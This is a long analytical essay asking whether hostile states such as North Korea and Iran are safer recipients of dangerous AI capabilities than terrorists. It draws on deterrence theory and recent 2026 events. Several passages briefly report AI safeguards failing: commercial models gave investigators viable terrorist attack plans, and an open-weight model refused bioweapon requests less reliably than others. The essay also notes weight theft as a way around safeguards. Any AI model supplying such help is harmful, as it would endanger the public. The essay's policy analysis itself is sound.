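# Deterrable states and undeterrable non-state actors as recipients of dangerous AI capabilities

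## The claim that states are safer recipients than terrorists

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help people find and exploit flaws in software, and developers now test whether the same systems could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. These abilities reach paying customers, rival firms, foreign governments and anyone who downloads a published model. One way to rank these recipients by danger is to ask whether the threat of punishment can restrain them. On this view, it is bad if a hostile government such as North Korea's or Iran's obtains a dangerous AI system, and much worse if a terrorist group does.

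The claim that states are safer recipients than terrorists comes from deterrence theory, familiar from the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. It relies almost entirely on deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an attack by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards. This depends on attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack and who ordered or supported it. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it will probably fail, for instance because the target has stockpiled vaccines or patched its software. It doesn't depend on attribution, because such defences also work against attackers who can't be identified.

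A non-state actor is a person, group or company that acts without being an organ of a state. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of 2026 essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan has in mind malicious individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations. But the term also covers companies such as OpenAI, whose offices, bank accounts and executives the US government can reach, so being a non-state actor does not by itself put anyone beyond punishment.

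### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A state has territory, leaders and wealth that others can strike.
2. When a state carries out a serious attack, its victims can trace the attack back to it.
3. A government that expects to lose territory, leaders or wealth in return will refrain from the most destructive things it could do.
4. A terrorist group or lone attacker lacks one or more of these features: it owns little that anyone can strike, or nobody can find out who it is, or it does not care enough about its own losses to hold back.
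5. Therefore the same capability is less dangerous in a state's hands than in the hands of a terrorist group or lone attacker.

Territory and traceability deter a state only if its government weighs what it could lose and believes that the victim will retaliate if attacked and leave it alone otherwise. Even if the argument is sound, this restraint covers only the worst uses, so a state could still spy and steal.

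The conclusion also depends on a premise the list omits, that the state keeps the capability to itself. If the government hands it to an armed group, or lets someone copy it, the terrorists have it as well and the comparison no longer holds. A state also has laboratories, an army and thousands of trained staff, so it could do far more harm with a given AI system than a small cell could. The state is "less dangerous" only if deterrence lowers the chance of an attack by more than those resources raise the damage.

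Another argument that states are safer recipients than terrorists relies on uplift instead of deterrence. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with AI than with other available means. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays, lists uplift relative to an actor's existing skills among the factors that determine the risk. A state with a weapons programme already employs experts, so a model may add little to what it can do, while a small group starts from almost nothing. People often conflate this argument with the one about deterrence, but it holds even if deterrence turns out to be weak. It doesn't show that a poor state with no experts of its own is a safer recipient.

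### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous AI capability is an AI system's ability to give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or disabling cyberattacks. This definition is narrower than Chan's catalogue, which also includes deepfakes, phishing, target selection and small autonomous drones. Stephen Casper, a co-author of *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), said in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his colleagues count an incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They took these figures from the definitions of critical incidents and risks in some AI laws.

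*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that AI could help terrorists with limited expertise cause far more harm, above all with biological weapons. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With AI guidance, the paper argues, a similar group could do far worse, especially with a pathogen, which copies itself and so can turn a small release into a pandemic. The paper reports that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests. However, those scores do not show that a novice could do the laboratory work. Practical obstacles, and not just missing knowledge, may also have limited the death toll in Tokyo, since the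 cult wanted to kill on a large scale and had obtained a chemical weapon.

The cyberattacks in question target power grids, water systems and banks. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators may leave such systems unrepaired for years because the machinery cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. They wrote in 2025 that only states and very skilled operatives had the expertise to mount an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but warned that AI could spread that ability much more widely. The worry about cyberattacks has since become more concrete. According to AsiaOne's May 2026 report *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed major software vulnerabilities, banks were making urgent repairs, and government officials feared that criminals or terrorists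 would use the model to disrupt the financial system.

### How capabilities spread

The most ordinary route is paid access, in which customers send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. Chan notes that several hundred dollars buys the use of models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Casper thinks a company that uses all of these tools can make its model very secure, though not perfectly secure.

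AI companies do not always keep terrorists from using their systems. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. Its investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from four leading commercial systems. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, also told Juelich that the group had used major AI systems in its operations. None of the cases she describes has yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack, so they are evidence that terrorists want these tools and can get them, but much weaker evidence that the tools make catastrophe possible.

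A second route is publication. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced such models. American companies mostly keep their best systems closed, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country needed more open models to compete. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than US models did. Casper expects that the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack will probably involve either an open-weight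 model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

Dangerous capabilities can also spread through theft. A hacker, spy or disaffected employee who copies a model's weights can use it without the developer's oversight and strip out its safeguards. A rival can try to reproduce what a model does without taking the weights, and the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems.

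The last route is through chips, the specialised processors needed to train and run AI models. A recipient that buys or smuggles enough of them can build the capability itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. A terrorist group is unlikely to get enough chips to fill a datacentre, so for training new models this route matters mostly for states, including small hostile ones.

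These routes differ in whether anyone can choose the recipient. A company can refuse to sell to a customer, and a government can refuse to license chip exports to a country, but publication gives the model to hostile states and terrorists at the same time. Someone who thinks states are the safer recipients therefore has reason to fear open release more than theft by a foreign government. Hendrycks and colleagues draw this conclusion, writing that theft by a rival superpower is concerning but that public release of weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat".

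### Who makes the claim

The contrast is older than modern AI. In September 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, the George W. Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that declared America was threatened "less by conquering states than we are by failing ones" (quoted in PBS, 2002). Its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, sorts adversaries by how well deterrence works on them. It describes the Soviet Union as cautious, at least after the Cuban missile crisis, and says deterrence worked against it. It considers the threat of retaliation alone "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states, because they take more risks and gamble with their people's lives. It says traditional deterrence "will not work" against terrorists, because they seek martyrdom, target civilians and have no state to retaliate against,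 which is their "most potent protection".

The administration defined rogue states as governments that brutalise their own people, disregard international law, seek weapons of mass destruction, sponsor terrorism and reject basic human values. It discussed Iraq and North Korea. It conceded that neither these states nor terrorists could match the Soviet Union's destructive power, but argued that their greater readiness to use weapons of mass destruction made the world more dangerous.

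The 2002 US National Security Strategy ranks terrorists as harder to deter than hostile states. The Bush administration nevertheless feared that states that sponsor terrorism would also have the worst weapons, and it claimed a right to strike first against both terrorists and hostile states. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* observes that this included striking an enemy without specific evidence of a coming attack. A government making the case for preventive force has a motive to play down deterrence, so its pessimism about rogue states is weak evidence of how they behave.

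Hendrycks and colleagues apply the contrast to AI. They argue that great powers restrain one another because a state that races for a dominating lead must expect rivals to sabotage its project through espionage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missile strikes. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They consider rogue actors less predictable and would therefore keep the capability out of their hands. In remarks that accompanied the paper, Hendrycks wrote that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways, but "nonstate actors cannot be subject ...".

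The paper supports less of the claim than that sentence might suggest. Sabotage stops a rival from completing its project, which is closer to denial than to punishment, so we can infer little from such a standoff about whether a state that already holds a dangerous system would refrain from using it. More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues apply the phrase "rogue actor" to "terrorist groups and small pariah states" alike. They use North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, to illustrate the tactics of a rogue state. They also warn that threats of sabotage lose much of their value if rogue regimes or extremist factions acquire large stocks of chips. They distinguish the great powers from everyone else, so the paper does not support the view that North Korea is a safe recipient.

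The claim that states are safer recipients than terrorists has two versions. The narrow one covers only great powers, such as the United States and China. The broad one covers every state, including North Korea and Iran. The 2002 strategy comes closest to the broad version, since it describes deterrence as "less likely to work" against rogue states but says it "will not work" against terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports only the narrow version.

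Governments have begun to act on something like the narrow version. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China, rivals that both have the technology, would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He did not mean that China was a safe recipient. He said in the same interview that the talks were possible because America was ahead, and Washington continued to restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese firms.

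Qi agrees that the two countries share an interest in stopping malicious non-state actors, but doubts that states and non-state actors can be neatly separated. Models, data, cloud services and skilled people constantly cross borders, and private companies and individual developers often sit between a state's rules and a non-state user. If he is right, it will often be unclear which kind of recipient a capability has reached.

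### The argument's place in the dispute over power

The claim also appears in the dispute over who should control AI. People who want to restrict access say that a few accountable holders are safer than many unaccountable ones. Deterrence supports this view even if the holders are not good, because a government that others can find and punish has much more reason to behave than an anonymous stranger with a downloaded model. Critics answer that the few may abuse their AI against rivals or their own citizens. Opponents of chip export controls, whose case Hendrycks and colleagues summarise in order to reject it, say that such controls would concentrate power and enable a one-world government, and that open release is no real danger because AI favours defenders. Beijing similarly accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Associated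 Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Some advocates of restriction share part of the critics' fear. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any single project that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI and warn that AI surveillance might sustain "an unshakable totalitarian regime", but they still hold that the most dangerous models must stay out of public circulation.

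## How the threat of punishment restrains a state

Deterrence theory took its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists asked how to restrain an enemy whose bombers and missiles they could not reliably stop. Its best-known text is *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) dates the sustained study of coercion in the social sciences to that book.

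In "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling separates brute force from coercion. An army that uses brute force takes what it wants or keeps an attacker out, whatever its opponent wishes. A government that coerces threatens to hurt its opponent, and the threat works only by changing what the opponent decides to do. Unlike brute force, which works when an army uses it, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Schelling's example is the American threat to destroy Soviet society after a Soviet surprise attack. Killing a hundred million people would not stop the attack, so the threat was useful only if it kept the attack from starting.

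The political scientist Glenn Snyder made a similar distinction between deterrence and defence. Deterrence acts on the enemy's intentions, he wrote, whereas defence reduces the enemy's ability to do harm. His *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to weigh the two in a single framework.

A government that wants to deter by punishment needs four things.

Deterrence first requires capability, the means to hurt the attacker. Wohlstetter (1959) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that these means must survive the attacker's first strike. Bombers that the attacker can destroy on the runway, for example, do not deter it.

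The threat must also be credible, meaning that the attacker believes the government would carry it out. Snyder thought this was the weak point of nuclear punishment. Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that an attacker can be fairly sure a state will fight back on the battlefield and can estimate the losses. Nuclear retaliation would hurt far more, but the attacker has reason to doubt that it will come, since the retaliating state must expect the same in return. One remedy was to station American troops on the front line in Europe as a tripwire, because a president could hardly ignore an invasion that had killed them. Schelling adds in the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, that seeming fully rational does not always help a leader. An opponent may doubt that a cool-headed leader would risk ruin, but be less sure that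 an erratic one would hold back.

The third requirement is communication. The attacker has to know which acts will bring punishment, and vague warnings don't make that clear. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* advises American officials to stop talking about "malign influence" and to name the specific acts they want to prevent.

The last is assurance, the promise that the punishment will not come if the other side refrains. Schelling held that the pain must appear to depend on the victim's own behaviour. The prospect of certain death may stun someone, he wrote, but "it gives him no choice". He also thought coercion requires enemies to share some interest. If each side wanted the other's suffering above all else, neither could offer to withhold it in exchange for anything.

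### The deterrence condition

These requirements can be put into a simple inequality. The threat of punishment deters an attack when

a × r × C > B

where a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r is the chance that the victim retaliates once it has done so, C is what the retaliation would cost the attacker, and B is what the attacker expects to gain. All four are the attacker's own estimates. Glaser (2011) describes deterrence as leading an adversary to believe that an action would cost more than it brings, so a victim that would certainly retaliate still fails to deter an attacker who thinks it won't.

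Suppose a = 0.9, r = 0.8, C = 100 and B = 10. The expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, which exceeds the expected gain of 10, so the attacker holds back. The table changes one term at a time.

| Change | Expected punishment | Expected gain | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10 | Refrain |
| Chance of identification falls to 0.1 | 8 | 10 | Attack |
| Chance of retaliation falls to 0.1 | 9 | 10 | Attack |
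| Cost of retaliation falls to 10 | 7.2 | 10 | Attack |
| Expected gain rises to 80 | 72 | 80 | Attack |

In this example, a single term has to fall a long way before deterrence fails. The chance of identification, a, would have to drop below one in eight, for instance. But because the terms multiply, smaller declines in two of them can be enough. If a alone falls to 0.3, the expected punishment is 24, and if r alone falls to 0.3, it is 27, both still above 10. If both fall to 0.3, the expected punishment is 9 and the attack goes ahead. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure a government's gains and losses on one scale.

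Yamashita gives an older formula by the political scientist Alexander George, p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the chance of retaliation, C the cost to the aggressor, R the further damage it risks and B its gain. The formula has no separate term for identification, which made sense when the feared attack was a Soviet invasion of West Germany and the attacker would have been obvious. It also multiplies the gain by the chance that no retaliation comes, so with p = 0.72, C + R = 100 and B = 10, the attacker weighs 72 against 2.8. This assumes that retaliation would undo the gain, which suits an invasion that a counterattack can reverse, but not a theft or an act of revenge, where the attacker keeps the money or the satisfaction even after retaliation.

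Neither formula includes assurance. To add it, let q be the chance that the attacker suffers the same cost even if it refrains. Attacking then raises the chance of punishment only from q to a × r, and the condition becomes (a × r − q) × C > B. If q is zero, the left side is still 72 in the example. If the attacker thinks it has a 65% chance of being punished even if it refrains, the left side falls to 7 and the threat no longer deters, although the victim is as able and willing to retaliate as before.

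### Waltz and Sagan on weak and radical governments

The condition treats a state as a single decision-maker that adds up costs and gains. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan long disagreed about whether weak or radical governments behave that way. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. A later book by Waltz and Sagan, with the same main title, sets out both sides.

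Waltz's case rests on the size of C, the harm a government would suffer from retaliation. If that harm is 10,000 instead of 100, even a 1% chance of retaliation is an expected loss of 100, which outweighs most things a government could hope to win. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), Waltz concluded that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, especially weak ones, that minor nuclear states have even better reasons than major ones to avoid fighting each other, and that countries whose politics are hardest to control are the least likely to start a weapons programme. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review, notes that he applied this to radical regimes too, expecting a nuclear Iraq to be more cautious than a non-nuclear one, as he had earlier said of Libya. Neither country built a bomb, so nobody could test the prediction.

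Sagan, writing about India and Pakistan, objects that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, and that their interests and habits differ from those of the leader they serve. He doesn't argue that such leaders are irrational. For deterrence to work, a new nuclear state and its rivals must avoid preventive war while one side is still arming, build forces that can survive a first strike, and prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Sagan expects some organisations to fail at each. Officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do, and in some new nuclear states they hold much of the power. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* adds that an unpopular civilian government may avoid building a competent, professional army, because such an army could overthrow it. Fear of a coup may therefore make a government's control over its weapons less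 reliable.

Schelling partly answers the problem of accidents in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, where he argues that decisions, not accidents, cause wars. An accident matters because of how someone decides to respond to it. Deterrence can still restrain that decision if the leader has accurate information and enough time to decide. Sagan worries that the organisations involved will not give the leader that information or time.

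Arms Control Wonk jokes that the debate is unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This difference in the burden of proof matters less than it seems for the claim that states are safer recipients than terrorists, because that claim is comparative and can still hold if deterrence occasionally fails, unless a failure is catastrophic. Sagan's point about organisations is a bigger problem for the claim, and it probably applies more strongly to AI than to warheads. A government can lock up a few dozen warheads and never use them, but its hackers and laboratories would use an AI system every day, often without asking the head of state.

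### Statistical tests

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent give something up or change its behaviour, rather than to deter it from acting. They compared more than 200 such threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than the rest. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and because using them would harm the user too much for the threat to be believable in an ordinary dispute.

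Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which gave him 52 pairings of states, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. His conclusion differs from Sechser and Fuhrmann's, but the two are compatible in principle, since they compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, while he compared larger arsenals with smaller ones. However, his sample is small, and the same few superpower confrontations weigh heavily in it.

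Gartzke and Jo found in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009) that having nuclear weapons had little effect on how often states got into military disputes, though it seemed to bring them diplomatic influence.

These studies are consistent with the narrower belief that nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack, but they can't confirm it, because successful deterrence leaves no event to count and governments choose which crises to enter partly by guessing how they will end. The studies suggest that the threat of enormous punishment restrains at most the largest attacks, and they give no reason to expect it to restrain a hostile state's other actions.

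### North Korea

North Korea has not invaded the South since the 1953 armistice, and it has not used a nuclear weapon in an attack since it first tested one in 2006. Threats of retaliation are a plausible reason for both, although it might also have held back because it expected to lose.

The list of things North Korea has done undeterred is longer. It built a nuclear arsenal despite sanctions and military threats. Its agents blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987, killing all 115 people on board. In 2010 a South Korean warship sank, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, which Pyongyang denied. Later that year North Korean artillery shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Its hackers also steal on a large scale. The regime has refrained when r and C were both high and gone ahead when it could expect a restrained response.

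Kim Jong-un's personal rule helps deterrence in one respect, because he would be the one to order an attack and would lose everything if the United States responded with full force. But his subordinates have good reasons to keep bad news from him, and nobody can overrule him if he misjudges the odds. Punishments that hurt his population, such as sanctions or even the bombing of a city, may do him little harm. But he would lose his power or his life in a coup or a missile strike on his bunker, so the most effective threat is one to his rule.

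This kind of threat is also the hardest to combine with assurance. If Kim believes that his enemies intend to remove him whatever he does, then q is high and he gains little from restraint. A 2022 North Korean law reflects this fear by providing for an automatic nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear forces. The law is also meant to deter Washington and Seoul by convincing them that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

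The threat of punishment does the least to restrain a ruler who expects his regime to fall anyway. A desperate attack might save him, and the threat adds almost nothing to the defeat he already foresees. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons but did not use them against a coalition whose declared aim was to free Kuwait. He might have used them if the coalition had set out to overthrow him, though there were other possible reasons for his restraint, and one case can't separate them. The 2002 US National Security Strategy attributed the difficulty of deterring hostile regimes to their leaders' willingness to take risks. Part of the difficulty may instead come from what those leaders think their enemies intend.

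### Iran and the war of 2026

Iran's record before 2026 is mixed. The Indian Express' *As Iran, US reach peace deal, a look at decades-long nuclear standoff* recounts that Iran suspended uranium enrichment under international pressure after a secret plant was exposed in 2002, and accepted limits on enrichment in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. Donald Trump abandoned that agreement in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. It hadn't built a bomb, perhaps because it feared attack or because being close to having one seemed to serve it well enough.

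Iran was much less cautious with conventional weapons. After an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani in 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 US service members suffered brain injuries. In April and October 2024, Iran fired missiles and drones directly at Israel, a country widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Iran presumably expected that Israel would not answer a conventional attack with a nuclear one, and Israel did not, instead hitting air defence systems in Iran.

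On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Anadolu's *How the US-Israel war with Iran unfolded over 108 days* (2026), they launched nearly 900 strikes in under 12 hours and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and dozens of senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, cutting off a route that had carried roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. Geo News' *How US-Israel war on Iran unfolded* (2026) dates a demand for Iran's "unconditional surrender" to 6 March. Two days later, Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor, a choice Trump called unacceptable.

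The fighting since then has stopped and restarted several times:

- **7 April:** Trump announced a two-week ceasefire, which the parties later extended indefinitely.
- **17 June:** The two governments signed a memorandum that ended the US naval blockade, reopened the strait and offered Iran relief from oil sanctions, as ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) relates.
- **8 July:** After Iranian attacks on merchant ships and American reprisals, Trump declared the deal "over", and US forces struck 90 targets.
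- **August:** Washington began what it called an "economic asphyxiation" campaign against Iranian trade and finance.
- **Late November:** Talks had stalled and attacks continued in the strait. On 24 November Iran's chief negotiator refused to talk until Washington met seven conditions, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran rules out talks with US until its seven conditions are met*. On 29 November, as News' *Iran says US drone struck fishing boat in Hormuz* (2026) reported, Iranian state media accused the United States of hitting a fishing boat.

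The war shows why punishment already under way leaves less to threaten. Before 28 February, the United States could offer to spare Iran's leader, generals and ports in return for restraint. Once it had helped to kill the leader and had closed the ports, it could no longer offer to spare him, and it had to reopen the ports before it could threaten to close them again. In the deterrence condition, C covers only what the regime still stands to lose. A demand for unconditional surrender also raises q, since a government that must give up everything to be spared gains little by holding back. Iran's deputy foreign minister argued this way in late November, calling the economic blockade an act of war and saying that Iran would take "all necessary measures" to lift it, according to Prothom Alo's *Tankers struck in Hormuz, as Iran says held talks with mediator Qatar*.

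The United States could still threaten worse, though. On 7 April Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reopened the strait, and the ceasefire followed within hours. That sequence does not prove that a regime under bombardment responds to a larger threat. Mint's *Iran War Timeline* (2026) lists a 48-hour deadline on 21 March, two postponements and another 48-hour deadline on 4 April, so Iran had reason to doubt him. Pakistan was also mediating, and the ceasefire gave Iran a pause in the bombing. The episode was also a case of compellence, so it is weaker evidence of what Iran would have refrained from doing if nobody had attacked it.

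The news timelines describe Iran using missiles, drones, naval mines and attacks on shipping, but no chemical or biological weapons. This may have been restraint by a regime that still had something to lose, since it survived the killing of its leader and went back to bargaining, or the regime may have had no such weapons ready. The war therefore does not show that Iran is beyond deterrence, though it does show that Iran will accept a great deal of punishment before giving way and that its enemies can weaken their threats by carrying them out.

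### Which uses of AI resemble a nuclear attack

Deterrence by punishment has its best record against nuclear use. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, radar and satellites could trace the missile to its source, and the catastrophic damage would put the victim under great pressure to respond. An AI-enabled attack with the same features should be about as easy to deter. If a government launched thousands of AI-guided drones from its own territory at a foreign capital, or shut down a rival's power grid as the opening move of an invasion, the victim would know whom to blame.

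Most other uses lack at least one of these features. A government that used AI to design a pathogen and release it secretly could cause a catastrophe as large as a nuclear attack, but the outbreak might look natural for weeks, and *a* might stay low even after scientists had traced the germ to a laboratory. The risk that a pandemic could spread to its own people gives such a government a reason to refrain that doesn't depend on retaliation. Covert sabotage of a bank or a water system might also be serious and leave the victim unsure who did it. Few governments would start a war over theft, extortion or spying, even after naming the culprit, so *r* is low for any punishment harsh enough to deter.

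In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Joseph Nye calls the nuclear analogy misleading for hacking in general, because hostile acts online are frequent, ambiguous and hard to attribute, and in many respects resemble crime, which states deter only imperfectly. He identifies four ways to discourage them: punishment, denial, entanglement (the attacker depends on the systems it would damage) and norms. He argues that uncertainty about who attacked does little to weaken the last three. This matters when comparing states with terrorists, because a trading nation is entangled with its victims and may care about its reputation even when nobody can prove what it did. Entanglement and reputation restrain North Korea least, because it has little foreign trade and not much reputation to protect.

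### AI and nuclear deterrence in Korea

AI can also change existing nuclear deterrence. In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim Sang-bae, a political scientist at Seoul National University, argues that South Korea had relied on its lead in AI to offset the North's nuclear weapons, and that this lead now matters less. He accepts that the North cannot build leading models, since it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. But it can still use older graphics cards and mobile processors for particular jobs, such as analysing reconnaissance images, tracking targets and steering drones. In October 2026 it displayed small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. Kim thinks that it gained experience of drone warfare from Russia's war in Ukraine, may gain access to Chinese technology through joint research, and takes much of the rest from open-source software.

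The column makes two arguments with different implications. One is that AI makes North Korean weapons harder to intercept. This would weaken South Korea's deterrence by denial, because an attack would be more likely to succeed, but the threat of retaliation would remain. The evidence for this argument is thin so far, since a staged demonstration shows what Pyongyang wants others to believe, and Kim reports some of the capabilities only secondhand.

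Kim's other argument is that North Korea might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons, if its leaders came to think that South Korean AI could find and destroy their nuclear arsenal. This is the other side of the problem that worried Wohlstetter, because a government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to use them early. South Korea's defence plans already include pre-emptive strikes on the North's missiles and heavy retaliation against its leadership. Better targeting would make both more credible, but it would also make it harder to assure Kim Jong-un that he will be safe if he refrains from attacking. The risk would exist even if North Korea had no AI of its own, and it would grow with each improvement in the systems that South Korea builds to deter the North.

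## Why terrorists are harder to deter, and what does deter them

After the September 11 attacks, many American officials and scholars decided that threats of punishment were useless against terrorists. Research on deterring terrorism began as a reaction to those attacks, according to Sin's *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), and much of it argues that the sceptics dismissed deterrence too soon. The sceptics had several reasons for doubt, and each applies to some terrorists better than others.

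### Four reasons for doubt

Many terrorist groups have no territory, capital city or army that their victims can strike. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, call this the "return address problem". Groups often claim their attacks, so the victim may know who is responsible and still have no target to strike. In the deterrence condition, a × r × C > B, the lack of a target mainly lowers r, the chance of retaliation. The problem is worst with clandestine networks, such as al-Qaeda after it lost its Afghan bases in 2001.

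Some attackers are also willing to die, so threats do little to deter them. This is truer of suicide bombers than of the people who send them. Osama bin Laden, for example, praised martyrdom but spent nearly ten years in hiding.

Punishment can even help the attacker. If the victim answers a bombing by destroying a neighbourhood, some of the survivors may join the group. For a group that wants this, C is negative, and a more certain response makes an attack more attractive. Provoking retaliation makes most sense for groups that compete for the support of a particular population, such as Hamas. Trager and Zagorcheva accept this danger but argue that states can choose narrower punishments, aimed only at the attackers.

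Finally, a few groups believe that a catastrophe will purify the world. An assurance that it will be spared if it holds back has little effect on such a group, because it may not want to be spared. Aum Shinrikyo attacked even though it had property, businesses and a leader whom the police could find.

| Type of actor | What it can lose | Main obstacle to punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial group | Land, income, leaders, its rule over people | Retaliation may win it supporters |
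| Clandestine network | Members, money, its cause | Members are hard to find |
| Apocalyptic cult | Often property and a known leader | It may welcome catastrophe |
| Lone attacker | Life, freedom, family | He may plan to die, or expect never to be caught |

Lone attackers are the most varied of the four. Some expect to die in the attack, while others want to avoid being caught, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who mailed and planted bombs in the United States for 17 years before his arrest. The threat of prison can deter attackers like him only if they think the police will find them.

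All of these obstacles can arise even when terrorists are rational. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that most terrorist groups rank their goals and choose methods that serve them, and that deterrence requires only that groups be rational enough for the prospect of bad consequences to affect their decisions.

### What the people behind an attack can lose

*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a study by the think tank RAND for the Pentagon's research agency, recommended broadening deterrence to include a range of influences, from winning people over to destroying one group as a warning to the next. Sceptics often quote its judgement that deterrence is "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism, but the study did not propose abandoning deterrence.

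Davis and Jenkins's main idea is that a terrorist group is a system of people who value different things. The system includes leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers, clerics who justify the violence and a population that shelters the group. Davis and Jenkins saw little hope of deterring bin Laden and thought killing or capturing him was more promising. But some of his financiers lived comfortably and had families and reputations to protect. If a government traces the money after one attack and punishes the donors, it may deter people from funding the next.

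They also separate terrorists driven by the action itself or by religious commitment (Type A) from those with practical political aims (Type B). They expect Type B terrorists to stop once violence is no longer useful, but think states must usually eradicate or isolate Type A. They put al-Qaeda's leaders in Type A and many of the people around them in Type B.

Even committed terrorists dislike operational risk. Davis and Jenkins argue that a man who would give his life for a spectacular success may not give it for a failure. Trager and Zagorcheva add that this makes attacks easier to deter early in planning. Suppose a recruit values a successful attack at 100 and counts capture as a loss of 60. When planning starts, the chance of success may be only 10%, so his expected gain is 10. A 20% chance of capture, an expected loss of 12, is then enough to deter him. On the day of the attack, with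 an 80% chance of success, his expected gain is 80, which outweighs even the loss of 60 from certain capture.

AI could weaken both arguments. If it raised the recruit's initial chance of success to 30%, the chance of capture would have to exceed 50% to deter him. And if it let three people do work that used to take thirty, the plot might not need a financier or supplier whom the police could deter with threats.

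### Threatening the cause

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that states can deter people who don't fear death by threatening the political goals they would die for. They sort groups by motivation, meaning how much more the members value their political goals than their lives, freedom and property, and by whether the state could tolerate any of those goals.

When a terrorist group's motivation is low, the threat of prison or death may be enough to deter it. When its motivation is high but it wants something the state could partly accept, the state can threaten to put that goal out of reach. No punishment can deter a highly motivated group whose goals are completely opposed to the state's, although the group may hold back for a while to prepare a larger attack. Trager and Zagorcheva think that few groups belong in this last category. In 2005, they put only parts of the al-Qaeda network in it from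 the American point of view, because most groups cared mainly about a local conflict in which the United States had little at stake.

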